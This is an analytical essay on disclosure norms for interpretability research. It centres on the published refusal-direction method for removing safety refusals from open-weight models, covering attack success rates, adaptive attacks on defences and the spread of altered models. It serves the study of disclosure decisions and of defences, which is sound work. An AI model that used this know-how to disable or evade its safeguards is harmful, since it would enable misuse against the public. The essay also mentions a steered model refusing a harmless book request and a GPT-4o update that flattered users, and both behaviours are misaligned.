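# Publishing safety-relevant interpretability results: what to disclose, what to withhold, and when

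## What interpretability research finds, and who can use it

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, and much of it aims at safety. Developers train language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline harmful requests, a behaviour called refusal. Researchers have found roughly where refusal arises inside a number of models. People can use this knowledge to strengthen refusal or to remove it, so a team that makes such a finding has to decide whether to publish it, which details to leave out, and who should see those details first.

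### Weights, layers and activations

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine which output follows from which input, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". For example, a developer who has trained a model to refuse requests usually doesn't know how it does so.

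The model turns text into lists of numbers, one list for each word or piece of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from these lists and adds the result back in, so the state after any layer equals the original input plus the contributions of all layers so far. The model produces its next word from the final state. Researchers call the numbers computed along the way activations. Unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed while it runs, activations change with every prompt.

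A single number among the activations rarely has a clear meaning, because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore turned to patterns across many numbers. A state made of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a pattern is often a direction in that space. Moving the state along the direction makes some concept more present, and moving it the opposite way makes the concept less present. A refusal direction is one that largely governs whether the model refuses.

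### Locating a behaviour and testing the location

A study of refusal typically has two steps, and the difference between them matters a good deal for what a publication gives away.

Researchers first look for a candidate pattern in the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. Researchers can take the network apart and ask what each piece does, or start from a concept and look for the pieces that correspond to it. Work on refusal mostly starts from the concept. Researchers record the model's activations on harmful requests it declines and harmless ones it answers, then look for a consistent difference. If they find one, they have a candidate pattern and its layer coordinates, the exact places in the model where the pattern appears.

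At this point researchers have only a correlation. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in vocabulary and topic as well as in the response they get, so a pattern that only tracked talk of weapons might separate the two sets quite well without playing any part in the decision to refuse. Sharkey and colleagues make the same point about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a concept from a model's activations. They note that a probe detects what correlates with a concept, which may not be what the model uses.

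So the researchers add and remove the pattern to test whether it drives refusal. If it does, adding it should make the model decline a harmless request, and removing it should make the model comply with a harmful one. Removing or silencing part of a model to see what changes is called ablation. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) credits both tests to a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues and repeats the removal on four models. In each, removing a single direction sharply raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded. The paper calls such refusal mechanisms "fail-open" because the whole safeguard fails when one part fails.

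Passing both tests shows that a pattern can control refusal, but not that it is the whole mechanism or the only one, a caveat that Barez and colleagues attach to this example. Work that followed the 2024 paper supports the caveat. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that in 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each mediate refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues separated a model's representation of harm from its tendency to refuse. A model tricked into complying may still represent the request as harmful, so a defender could in principle monitor that representation even after an attacker has suppressed the refusal.

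To show that removing a pattern stops a model from refusing, a team has to remove the pattern and check that refusal stops, so the experiment that proves the finding is also the attack. Barez and colleagues count a study as mechanistic only if it rests on interventions of this kind. Good evidence therefore brings a paper close to attack-ready detail, meaning detail that lets a reader disable a safeguard without further research. A paper that reported only correlations would be safer to publish but would establish much less.

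### The same finding in two sets of hands

Defenders who have located a model's refusal mechanism can, most directly, monitor it while the model runs and reinforce it when something looks wrong. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a combination of the two, in which a detector decides when to steer the model along its refusal direction. Prefix injection, an attack that gets a model to open its reply as though it had already agreed, succeeded in 98.2% of attempts against the unprotected model and in 3.3% of 600 attempts against the protected one. Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes some judgement, and the study's four AI judges agreed unanimously on only 72.8% of prompts. Still, the two judges from other model families both put the protected model's failure rate at 2% or lower, so the effect does not seem to depend on one lenient judge.

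The result applies to prefix injection, which works from outside the model, through the text of the conversation. It doesn't extend to somebody who runs the model on their own computer, because they can leave the detector off.

Defenders have also tried to build this knowledge into training, so that the protection stays with the weights. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reviews several such attempts. DeepRefusal removes refusal directions during training, which forces the model to rebuild refusal in other ways. Another method plants a decoy signal so that attackers looking for the refusal direction remove the wrong thing. Attackers who adapted their search to the decoy got their success rate back up to 0.65. Designing defences like these requires knowing how refusal works, and they make attacks harder but do not stop them all.

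An attacker with access to a model's weights can remove the safety mechanism a paper describes, and one without access may still learn which inputs fail to trigger it. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation meeting, describes using such knowledge as a more targeted way of derailing a model and adds that the same understanding may enable defences.

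That symmetry holds for the knowledge, but I doubt that it has held in practice so far. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international panel of experts, judged that attackers and defenders had both become better at using knowledge of model internals, but that attackers still had the advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that interpretability techniques had seen little use in production systems. One person with a computer can remove refusal from a downloaded model, whereas a defence works only after a developer has adopted it.

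### What each use requires

Both uses require access to the model's internals, since monitoring a mechanism means reading activations as the model runs, and reinforcing or removing it means changing activations or weights. Who has that access depends on how the developer has released the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while people can use a hosted model only through its provider's service. Some arrangements fall in between, such as services that let customers retrain a model without giving them its weights.

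| Access | What an outsider can do with a published location | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to a hosted model | Send text, including text worked out on a similar open model | Patch the model, add filters, ban users, withdraw the model |
| Retraining through the provider's service | Retrain on chosen examples, without directly editing a chosen part | Screen the training examples, close the service |
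| Downloaded weights | Read, reinforce or remove the mechanism, or retrain the whole model | Publish a new version, which nobody has to adopt |

If a paper publishes a location inside an open-weight model, a reader can act on it directly. Independent researchers need the same access, because they cannot study activations they cannot see. They therefore tend to make their findings on the models where findings are easiest to misuse.

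Only the provider of a hosted model can read and change its internals. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* concluded from this that if attack and defence both come to rely on interpretability, further progress may favour the defenders of closed models. This barrier to outsiders can fail in two ways.

One possibility is that someone steals the weights. The thief could then strip the safeguards from a system its developer never meant to release, just as someone who downloads an open model can. The 2026 edition reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

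A finding may also carry over from one model to another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to identify vulnerabilities in similar closed models that would be harder to find by working on the closed model alone. It is uncertain how often this succeeds for refusal. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that steers one model may not transfer to another. Layer coordinates describe only one set of weights, but the repetition on four models suggests that the method for finding them transfers better. An attacker without access to a hosted model's internals cannot apply that method to it, and has to hope that a prompt developed on an open model will also work on the hosted one.

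### Why one model can be patched and the other cannot

If a published finding exposes a weakness in a hosted model, the provider can retrain the model, put a filter in front of it or take it offline. Every user gets the change at once because they all use the provider's copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper appeared.

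Hosting platforms can take down an open model, which deters casual users, but they cannot remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. A developer can release a corrected version, but an attacker who prefers the vulnerable one will keep it. Filters that run alongside the model do not help much either because, as Casper and colleagues observe, the person running an open model can trivially disable them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks spread irreversibly once the weights are released and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

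An attacker can undo a model's refusal without interpretability, through ordinary retraining on harmful examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Publishing where refusal is located in a model therefore does harm only to the extent that it makes undoing refusal faster or lets more people do it.

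### Two hazards that the debate mixes

People who worry about publishing interpretability research may fear that a result will help attackers disable safeguards, or that it will speed up the development of more capable models, leaving less time to make them safe.

The fear that interpretability will advance capabilities has a basis in the field's own stated goals. Sharkey and colleagues list better training and better inference (running a trained model) among them, along with monitoring models for dangerous reasoning. But a result can help people build stronger models and be of little use for removing safeguards, or the reverse. The discovery of induction heads, components that work together to let a model pick up a pattern from its prompt, might help someone design a stronger model but would offer very little to someone trying to strip out refusal. Knowing where refusal is located in a particular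 model's layers would help the second person much more than the first.

The remedies also differ. Leaving out the coordinates may slow an attacker, but it won't stop a general insight about training from spreading. Controlled access, which gives restricted material only to vetted people under agreed terms, can keep attack-ready detail from attackers while large AI laboratories use it to repair their models. But it would be a poor way to avoid speeding up AI development, since those laboratories are best placed to use what they learn to build a more capable model. The main subject here is the danger to safeguards.

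### Terms for the release decision

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Truth adds to the risk because a mistaken claim about where a model represents refusal would mostly waste an attacker's time. Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a weakness an agreed length of time before telling the public. Staged disclosure means releasing a result in parts, to different groups or at different times. It differs from the staged release of a model, in which a developer opens the model to progressively larger groups.

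Coordinated disclosure comes from computer security, where researchers who find a critical flaw generally notify the software's developers before the public, as Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* explains. Biologists faced the question of partial publication in 2011 and 2012, when they argued over whether to print the full methods of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible. Axios also describes a middle course for computer science: publishing a paper without the code or training data that someone could easily use to cause harm.

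Disclosure practice in computer security depends on someone being able to issue a fix. The developer of a hosted model can do that. For an open-weight model, early notice can still help the developer with the next version and help companies running the current one add their own protections, but it cannot fix the copies that attackers have.

Language model researchers have been slow to adopt these habits. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) surveyed papers on the security of language technology and found that most did not mention potential misuse and none discussed dual use, the possibility that the same work can serve both good and bad ends. Some papers that introduced defences described them as impossible to misuse. That claim would be hard to support for a defence that relies on a located refusal mechanism, because a full description of the defence would include the mechanism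 an attacker would want to remove.

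## The arguments for publishing and for holding back

In April 2023, interpretability researchers on LessWrong, an online forum used by many people in AI safety, debated whether they should publish their own work. Their main worry was that the work might help companies build more powerful models. Hardly anyone mentioned people who remove safeguards from models. Many of the arguments apply to those people too, but some don't, and a few support the opposite conclusion.

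### The 2023 post and its answer

The discussion started from *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that studies the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour. The post's first argument for publishing is that if alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) is hard, many researchers will have to combine partial solutions, and they can't combine work they haven't seen. Newcomers depend most on public papers because established researchers share drafts privately. A team that expects readers also checks its finding more carefully, and the readers may catch what the team missed.

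Publishing also helps careers and institutions. Academics need papers, newcomers need something to show an employer, and organisations need work that impresses funders. Interpretability papers at machine learning conferences also make outsiders aware of the field. According to the post, most of the direct help with alignment comes from a small community working on similar topics, while the other benefits are either vague, like community building, or personal, like citations.

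The main argument against publishing is that a finding may help capability research. It could be an advance in itself, inspire one, or give developers tools that shorten each round of trial and error. In 2023 there was little evidence of this. The post reported no known attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable, though two capability papers had named Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation. The post argued that this was not very reassuring, because tools good enough to help with safety would probably help with capability as well. The lack of evidence might only mean that interpretability wasn't yet much use for either.

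The record may look fuller now, depending on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an undated essay on Stanford University's website, credits sustained study of attention, the mechanism that relates the words of a text to one another, with "numerous fundamental improvements". But the essay counts informal analysis guided by intuition as interpretability, so those improvements are weak evidence about the more structured research debated in 2023.

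Some of the post's points are about risk in general. Nobody can take back a publication, because readers keep copies, and even if every copy vanished, someone might remember the method and rebuild it. Most findings change very little but a few change a great deal, so a team that has published five minor results without harm has learned hardly anything about what will happen when it publishes a major one.

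The post concludes that researchers should decide case by case, based on how far a finding advances alignment compared with capability. It recommends at first circulating work with high capability potential among a few trusted people and organisations, and publishing work with low potential widely. A team can also choose how many readers it wants, since a forum post or preprint falls between a private draft and a conference paper. The post ranks foundational insights as the riskiest type of work because they may change how people design or train models. Probes and other detection techniques carry less risk, and another example of a known kind of mechanism carries very little.

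### Sceptics of caution, and advocates of trusted groups

The post included opinions from several invited researchers, and readers added many more in the comments. Some thought the worry barely deserved attention. Richard, who gave only his first name, wanted to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work because so many other problems mattered more. One commenter argued that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so publishing helps the smaller group catch up. Another argued that a physicist with a specific reason to think fission research could lead to a bomb might withhold it, but that a general reluctance to publish physics would achieve almost nothing.

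Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, accepted that some results could do direct harm. He thought choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish it, since most work that would be harmful to publish is probably not worth doing. He feared that secrecy would paralyse a field that still had a hard problem to solve. Stephen Casper, who later led the survey of open-weight models with O'Brien and colleagues, also thought that researchers should often avoid work too risky to publish. He added that many interpretability techniques make a model perform worse, and that publishing might be especially important in those cases.

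The advice to pick safer projects is less useful for refusal, because defenders have to study refusal to strengthen it. A team also may not learn how easily others could abuse a mechanism until after finding it. Nanda conceded that the danger can be hard to judge ahead of time.

Other participants wanted to share less. James Payor expected that better understanding would help somebody design a larger, more complicated network that nobody would understand, and he preferred that researchers share insights with groups they trust. Lucius, who also gave only a first name, agreed with the sceptics that interpretability was too weak in 2023 to do much damage, but he expected this to change if the field succeeded. He pointed out that organisations had hardly any infrastructure for exchanging sensitive findings, even though the AI company Conjecture had written an internal secrecy policy. He suggested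 vetting and confidentiality agreements, or at least promises of confidentiality without legal force.

The two camps disagreed about how much publication norms would affect progress, which neither had measured. One commenter guessed that norms could change the speed of capability progress by something like 10%. Another agreed that the effect might be substantial but thought the proposed norms would also slow interpretability and do more harm than good. Two papers inspired by induction heads could not settle this disagreement.

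### Soares's case for closing some of the research

Shortly before, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, had argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that the research may eventually need to be done in private. He supports interpretability. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capability, and that closing it would hinder the growth it needed. But if it succeeds well enough to make a strategic difference, he expects researchers to stumble on serious capability improvements before they have made AI safe. They would therefore have to start working in private before they got that far.

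This requires someone to recognise the moment in advance. A commenter in the LessWrong debate doubted that anyone could, and expected researchers to learn only years after publication which insights had helped capabilities.

Soares grants that narrower sharing has real drawbacks for research, and that open sharing could in principle bring powerful AI sooner and still improve the odds of a good outcome, though he suspects it doesn't. He also thinks that people who campaign for secrecy should target open capability research long before interpretability. To reduce the drawbacks, he would like a network across organisations whose members share freely with each other and commit not to use what they learn to push the capability frontier. He doesn't claim to have a good solution, and says he wrote mainly so that people would keep acknowledging the tradeoff.

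One commenter replied to Soares that he underestimates the downsides of holding back because he pictures interpretability as a theory that a single insight might complete. Interpretability also produces software, which gets better because thousands of people use it, complain about it and make small corrections. The commenter would prefer a world where, in five years, capability is six months further ahead but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily. Those figures are guesses too, but the point about software is strong, because a tool with few users will probably stay poor even if a small closed network can easily share ideas. Another reader was concerned that if only cautious researchers hold back, the people who worry least will build the fastest-moving systems.

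### From capability to attacks

By 2026, researchers in the field were treating attacks as a separate concern. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, along with false confidence, failure in deployment and misallocated resources.

Several of the 2023 arguments still apply. Criticism from readers improves a study of refusal as much as any other study, and defenders need to build on each other's work. The argument that publication can't be undone is stronger for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the paper or the model. A lesser worry in the 2023 post also applies, that developers might train their models to pass published tests for deception without making them more honest, and that researchers should therefore keep some tests in reserve. Attackers can exploit a published defence in a similar way, as they did when they adapted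 to the decoy refusal signal.

The argument from numbers applies only to concerns about capabilities. Publishing may help a small field catch up with a large one, but that has no bearing on whether a particular detail helps more people remove refusal than repair it. Casper's observation about performance doesn't apply to safeguards either, because a technique that makes a model slightly worse at its tasks can still reveal how to disable one.

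The post's ranking of risks changes most. It puts foundational insights at the top, but they may be of little use for removing refusal. It puts one more example of a known mechanism near the bottom, but that might be exactly what an attacker needs if the mechanism is refusal and the example includes layer coordinates for a popular open model. Nanda and the post also both reassure beginners that an unmentored first project is very unlikely to do much harm. This is quite sensible about capability, since beginners rarely make foundational discoveries, but a beginner may well be able to repeat a published search for the refusal mechanism on a new model.

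The sceptics' own distinction between vague and specific suspicion is probably the most useful idea to carry over. A team that has just disabled refusal in its experiment has a specific suspicion.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) provides an existing framework for misuse, based on whether publishing research does more to help people cause harm or to help others prevent it. The paper followed OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back the weights of its larger GPT-2 language models for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from international relations, where it describes how easy attack is compared with defence.

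The framework's first factor for attackers is counterfactual availability, the chance that they would have the knowledge without the publication. They may discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers. In the case of refusal, skilled attackers could often discover it themselves, because researchers have published the general search method and anyone can download the models.

Attackers might also get the knowledge from another research team that publishes soon afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave this out of the calculation, arguing that a researcher should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They also exclude the argument that a paper adds little to what is already in print. The rule makes sense for future papers, because no team would ever withhold anything if each assumed that another would publish anyway. It is harder to accept for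 papers that have already appeared, because no future policy can withdraw them. Arditi and colleagues relied on such existing knowledge when they judged that their 2024 paper on refusal did not substantially change the risk from open models.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. This depends on whether they find the research and understand it, how much more skill and money they need, and whether defensive knowledge converts into an attack, which it does very easily for refusal. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a set of tests of how well models resist attempts to get round their safeguards, turns these questions into the practical one of whether the information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. A statement that one direction governs refusal in some model mostly documents a weakness, while a ready-to-load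 file containing that direction reduces the effort needed to exploit it.

Publication makes the most difference to people skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that zone depends on what a team releases. A new insight helps very capable people who had not quite reached it themselves, code helps those who could not have written it from the paper, and trained weights help those who could not have paid for the training. Leaving out the code does little to stop an expert, who can reconstruct it, but may stop a larger number of less skilled people.

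Under the framework, the benefit to defenders also depends on what they would have known anyway. A publication can give them an insight or only alert them to a problem. Developers of open models have known for years that people can remove a model's refusal behavior, so another warning would help them little, but details of how refusal works may still help them a lot.

Three further factors concern only defence: how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to deploy. A weakness built into the foundations of a system is harder to fix than a superficial one, and an attack that defenders can detect is easier to deter. Removing refusal from a downloaded model is almost undetectable, since it happens on the attacker's own computer. Deployment is easier when one organisation can fix a website for everybody than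 when a fix needs action from many people, who may not bother.

### Why the software lesson may not hold for AI

Shevlane and Dafoe think that computer security researchers are often right to publish software flaws after warning the vendor, because developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. They also argue that attackers may well find the flaw on their own, since finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

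These conditions can fail in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up the master-key system, and someone would have had to change the locks building by building. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

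Shevlane and Dafoe expect the conditions to fail often for AI, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. This works because people take a familiar voice as proof of identity, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Detection might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and screening phone calls would mean surveillance and false alarms. Many of the defenders are also large technology companies with their own AI researchers. These companies are the most likely to make a discovery unaided, so they gain less from publication.

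The two tentatively conclude from this that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They base this on theory and examples, without measurements. They also consider only security, and say that the wider benefits of open science could still justify a publication that harms security on balance.

Their main reason doesn't fit refusal well, because refusal is part of a technical system, not a social habit. The software lesson still holds fairly well for hosted models, which providers can patch. It fails for open-weight models, mostly because attackers control their own copies.

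### A simple test, with invented numbers

The formula below illustrates how some of these factors interact. It does not come from Shevlane and Dafoe, and all its numbers are invented.

Net benefit = D(1 − d) − A(1 − a)

D is the harm defenders would prevent if they knew a certain detail, and A is the harm attackers would do if they knew it, measured in the same units. The chance that defenders would learn the detail without publication is d, and the chance that attackers would is a. The formula multiplies each harm by the chance that the group would not otherwise know the detail, because publication changes nothing for people who already have it.

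Suppose D is 3 and A is 10, so the detail would do much more harm if misused than good if used well.

| Case | d | a | Harm prevented | Harm added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now; attackers very likely know already | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Publish now; attackers are less likely to know | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 |
| Publish after sharing the detail privately with defenders | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.7 |

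Publishing a dangerous detail can do more good than harm on average, as it does in the first case. The detail's potential harm there is over three times its potential benefit, but attackers would have had it anyway nine times out of ten, while defenders would have had it only half the time.

The second case changes only the estimate of what attackers would know, from 0.9 to 0.7, and the result changes sign. The break-even point is 0.85, and hardly any team could say with confidence whether its finding falls above or below that. An error in this estimate also changes the result more than the same error about defenders. A change of 0.1 in a moves the result by 1.0, while the same change in d moves it by only 0.3.

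The decision to publish can also depend on whether a team counts what other teams are likely to publish. Suppose a team sets a at 0.9, but 0.2 of that comes from its belief that a rival is about to publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would tell the team to leave the rival out, which lowers a to 0.7 and the net benefit from +0.5 to −1.5.

In the third case, the team has already told defenders privately, so most of those who could use the detail have it. Publishing now would prevent only 0.3 units of further harm and add 1.0. The private sharing already prevented 1.2 units (3 × 0.4) by raising d from 0.5 to 0.9, and a team that stops there keeps that whole gain if nobody leaks. A leak that raised a from 0.9 to 1 would add 1.0 units of harm, reducing the gain to 0.2.

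A team that shares privately and then publishes ends up with 1.2 − 0.7, or +0.5, the same as if it had published at once, because the formula doesn't include timing. In practice, telling defenders early is meant to let them finish a repair before attackers learn of the weakness, which would reduce A. If no repair can reach the copies that attackers hold, A doesn't change.

### What the formula leaves out

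The formula treats attackers as one group, although the Goldilocks zone implies that publication affects them very differently. Suppose experts account for 8 of the 10 units of harm and are certain to know the detail already, while less skilled people account for the other 2 and have a 50% chance of knowing it. Publication then adds 1.0 unit of harm, as in the first case of the table, but all of it comes from the less skilled. The team might avoid most of this harm by publishing the insight and withholding the code. To identify such options, the team would have to run the test separately for each kind of detail it might release, rather than make a single yes-or-no calculation.

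D also assumes that a fix exists and that people adopt it, because it counts only the harm that defenders would actually prevent. A team that sets D at 3 because its finding seems important, without considering who could act on it, will overstate the case for publishing. For a model whose weights are already on many computers, the right value may be much lower.

The formula also doesn't account for the fact that a team can publish after waiting but can't withdraw what it has published. This is a reason to wait when the formula gives a value close to zero and the team expects to know more in a few months, for instance about whether a repair works. But while the team waits, other researchers can't check or build on the result. The formula also leaves out the benefits in the 2023 post, from criticism to the growth of the field, and the harm of speeding up capability.

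Finally, the people who estimate the numbers may have an interest in publishing. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate AI search engines by planting material online, justifies its own publication with similar reasoning, though without a formula. It argues that companies already sell this kind of manipulation, so attackers can buy the know-how, while defenders need the measurements to set priorities and policymakers need them to judge how serious the problem is. The study withholds its templates for generating the planted material because they would make misuse easier. This reasoning is sensible, but a team that wants to publish has an incentive to believe that attackers already know what it would reveal.

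Teams that want to withhold something have the opposite incentive. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for information hazards can become a cover for "selective opacity" if no procedure governs who may use it and on what grounds. A company that does not want to reveal a weakness in its model need only set A high enough to justify withholding it, and outsiders who cannot see the detail will find it hard to object.

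## What happened after the refusal direction was published in 2024

The refusal direction is a useful case for comparing estimates like these with what happened, because the team that published it explained why it expected little harm and its supervisor later looked back at the results. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction largely controls refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They published the method in full.

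### From a forum post to a conference paper

On 27 April 2024, before the paper came out, the team published the method in a preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They did the work in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, in which experienced researchers mentor newer ones, with Neel Nanda as the main supervisor.

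The team found a way to remove refusal during basic research that had a different goal. It wanted to trace the circuit behind refusal, the components that work together to produce it, but got only a rough outline and learned little from it. Andy Arditi then used some of the partial results to make a model comply, which Nanda later called a fallback idea.

To test the removal, the team gave the models 100 harmful requests from ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. It checked the answers for stock refusal phrases and had a separate AI classifier judge whether the content was harmful, because an answer can contain no refusal phrase and still be harmless. The team also added the direction while models answered 128 harmless requests. One model then refused to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that doing so would be unethical.

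The forum post explained the procedure step by step and linked to a notebook of code that readers could run. The paper followed on 17 June, also with code, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published it in the main track that year. Anyone could already read and run the method, so the conference's reviewers could not have kept it from attackers.

### Why the team expected little harm

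In the forum post, the team asked whether publishing a new way to remove a model's safeguards was good on balance. Other researchers had already shown that retraining a model on malicious examples cheaply undoes refusal. Every chat model in the study also had a public base version from before safety training. The team conceded that its method was simpler and cheaper than retraining but did not think disclosure introduced new risk.

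Arditi and colleagues made a more modest claim in their paper two months later. In its ethics statement, they estimated that altering a 70-billion-parameter model would cost less than $5 in computing, and acknowledged that the method "marginally lowers the bar". They still judged that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights. This claim is easier to defend than the April version, since making an attack cheaper will normally increase the risk at least slightly.

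The point about base models is the weaker of the team's two reasons. A base model hasn't been trained to refuse, but it also hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Someone who wants help with a harmful task would get more from a chat model that still follows instructions but no longer refuses.

Nanda has since said he assumed at the time that anyone who really wanted a model without refusals would retrain one. He also thought that, for open models, only one person had to do this, because everyone else could use the result. In terms of the net-benefit test, he put the chance that attackers already had an equivalent method close to 1. At that probability, publishing adds very little harm.

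The team also hoped that people deciding whether to release the weights of more powerful models would consider the result, and that developers would look for sturdier safety training. The attack also confirmed the team's understanding of the model's internals. Nanda told readers of the forum post that the goal had been to check that understanding by seeing whether the team could use it to accomplish anything on a real task.

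### Demand that the supervisor did not foresee

One commenter doubted that anyone who compared all the ways of removing refusal would choose the refusal-direction method over carefully tuned retraining. Nanda speculated in reply that it might be the better choice where memory or computing power was very limited. He was willing to count it as a partial success for interpretability even if it turned out slightly worse than retraining.

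The technique became very popular. Nanda later added to that exchange that Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, listed over 2,000 models with the usual label for a variant of the technique in their names. By the time he wrote a longer retrospective under the forum post, there were about 5,000, and three had been downloaded more than 100,000 times each.

In the retrospective, he says he was wrong about demand. He guesses that people preferred the method because it was easier and cheaper than retraining, and because others had written good software libraries and tutorials for it. He thinks this mattered especially to open-source users with few resources. These users seem to fit Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", since many could presumably follow a tutorial but would not have assembled a set of harmful examples and paid for a training run.

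The new method's ease also appealed to at least one expert. Simon Lermen knew how to remove safeguards by retraining, having co-written earlier work on it. According to Nanda, he still used the new method, with some help from Arditi, on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. He wanted to use the altered model to create data for red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

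The team based its argument on what attackers could already do, and it was right about that. But the number of people who remove refusal also depends on how much effort it takes. An easier method may lead many less determined people to remove refusal, even if it doesn't let determined attackers do anything new.

The two counts are rough because they depend on what people name their models. They miss altered models with other names and may count one model several times if it comes in different file formats. The label also covers adaptations of the 2024 method. Nanda believed that some of these add a little training after the edit to repair damage to the model. Even so, a rise from 2,000 to 5,000 is hard to reconcile with his original assumption that people who cared would just retrain.

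### Would the altered models have existed anyway?

Nanda still thinks that open models without refusals would have been available without the paper, and that it hasn't made a big difference in that respect. Casper and colleagues found thousands of models that people had retrained to disable safeguards. This gives some support to Nanda's view, because retraining doesn't depend on the refusal direction.

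Other researchers had also come close to the same discovery. Andy Zou, who had worked on a 2023 paper about reading and steering models' internal representations, objected in the preview's comments that a demonstration in that paper's public code already bypassed refusal. Arditi's team, which had not known about the demonstration, replied that it covered a single prompt on a single model, whereas the team's own method worked consistently and left the model coherent. Another commenter had published an earlier attempt that damaged the model's coherence too much to be useful. The team then added a related work section to the forum post.

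The argument was about academic credit, but it also suggests that several groups were working on the same problem with similar tools. If so, one of them would probably have found a reliable method before long, even without the 2024 paper. Zou's demonstration was already public, and withholding the paper would not have removed it.

A team in this position has reason to stress what is new in its work to get credit, and what is already known to show that publication is safe. The forum post called the technique novel and said in the same sentence that it brought no new risks. Both claims can be true, because a new method may do something people could already do by other means. The method's practical effects, such as changes in cost and reliability, are better evidence of how much attackers gained than the team's description.

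Those practical changes may explain why the 2024 technique spread. Zou's demonstration came first, but the label on Hugging Face comes from an adaptation of the Arditi team's work, which suggests that an idea can be public for months and reach few of the people who would use it. Testing on 13 models gave readers good reason to expect that the method would work on another one, and the post included instructions for trying it. In the comments, people asked for help applying it to Llama 3, shared code and discussed improvements.

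Nanda's point that one determined person is enough works well for a single model, since everyone can use the first altered copy. But developers keep releasing new open models, and someone has to alter each one separately. A cheap method makes it more likely that someone will do so quickly, even for obscure models. If the team had withheld its paper, altered versions would most likely have appeared later and for fewer models, though nobody knows how long the delay would have lasted.

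### What researchers gained

Nanda thinks the paper's effect on research outweighs all its other effects. It has over 400 citations, more than any other paper he has supervised in the programme. For a while, when he asked people what had drawn them into mechanistic interpretability, they often named this paper. He also reports that it inspired at least some research at all the frontier labs, and he singles out a paper from Meta on guarding against the technique.

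He is judging his own project, and citations measure attention more than benefit. Attack research also draws on the finding. Later forum posts that link to the preview include one on immunising models against harmful retraining (June 2024), but also one on using interpretability to craft attacks (March 2025) and one on breaking OpenAI's gpt-oss (September 2025).

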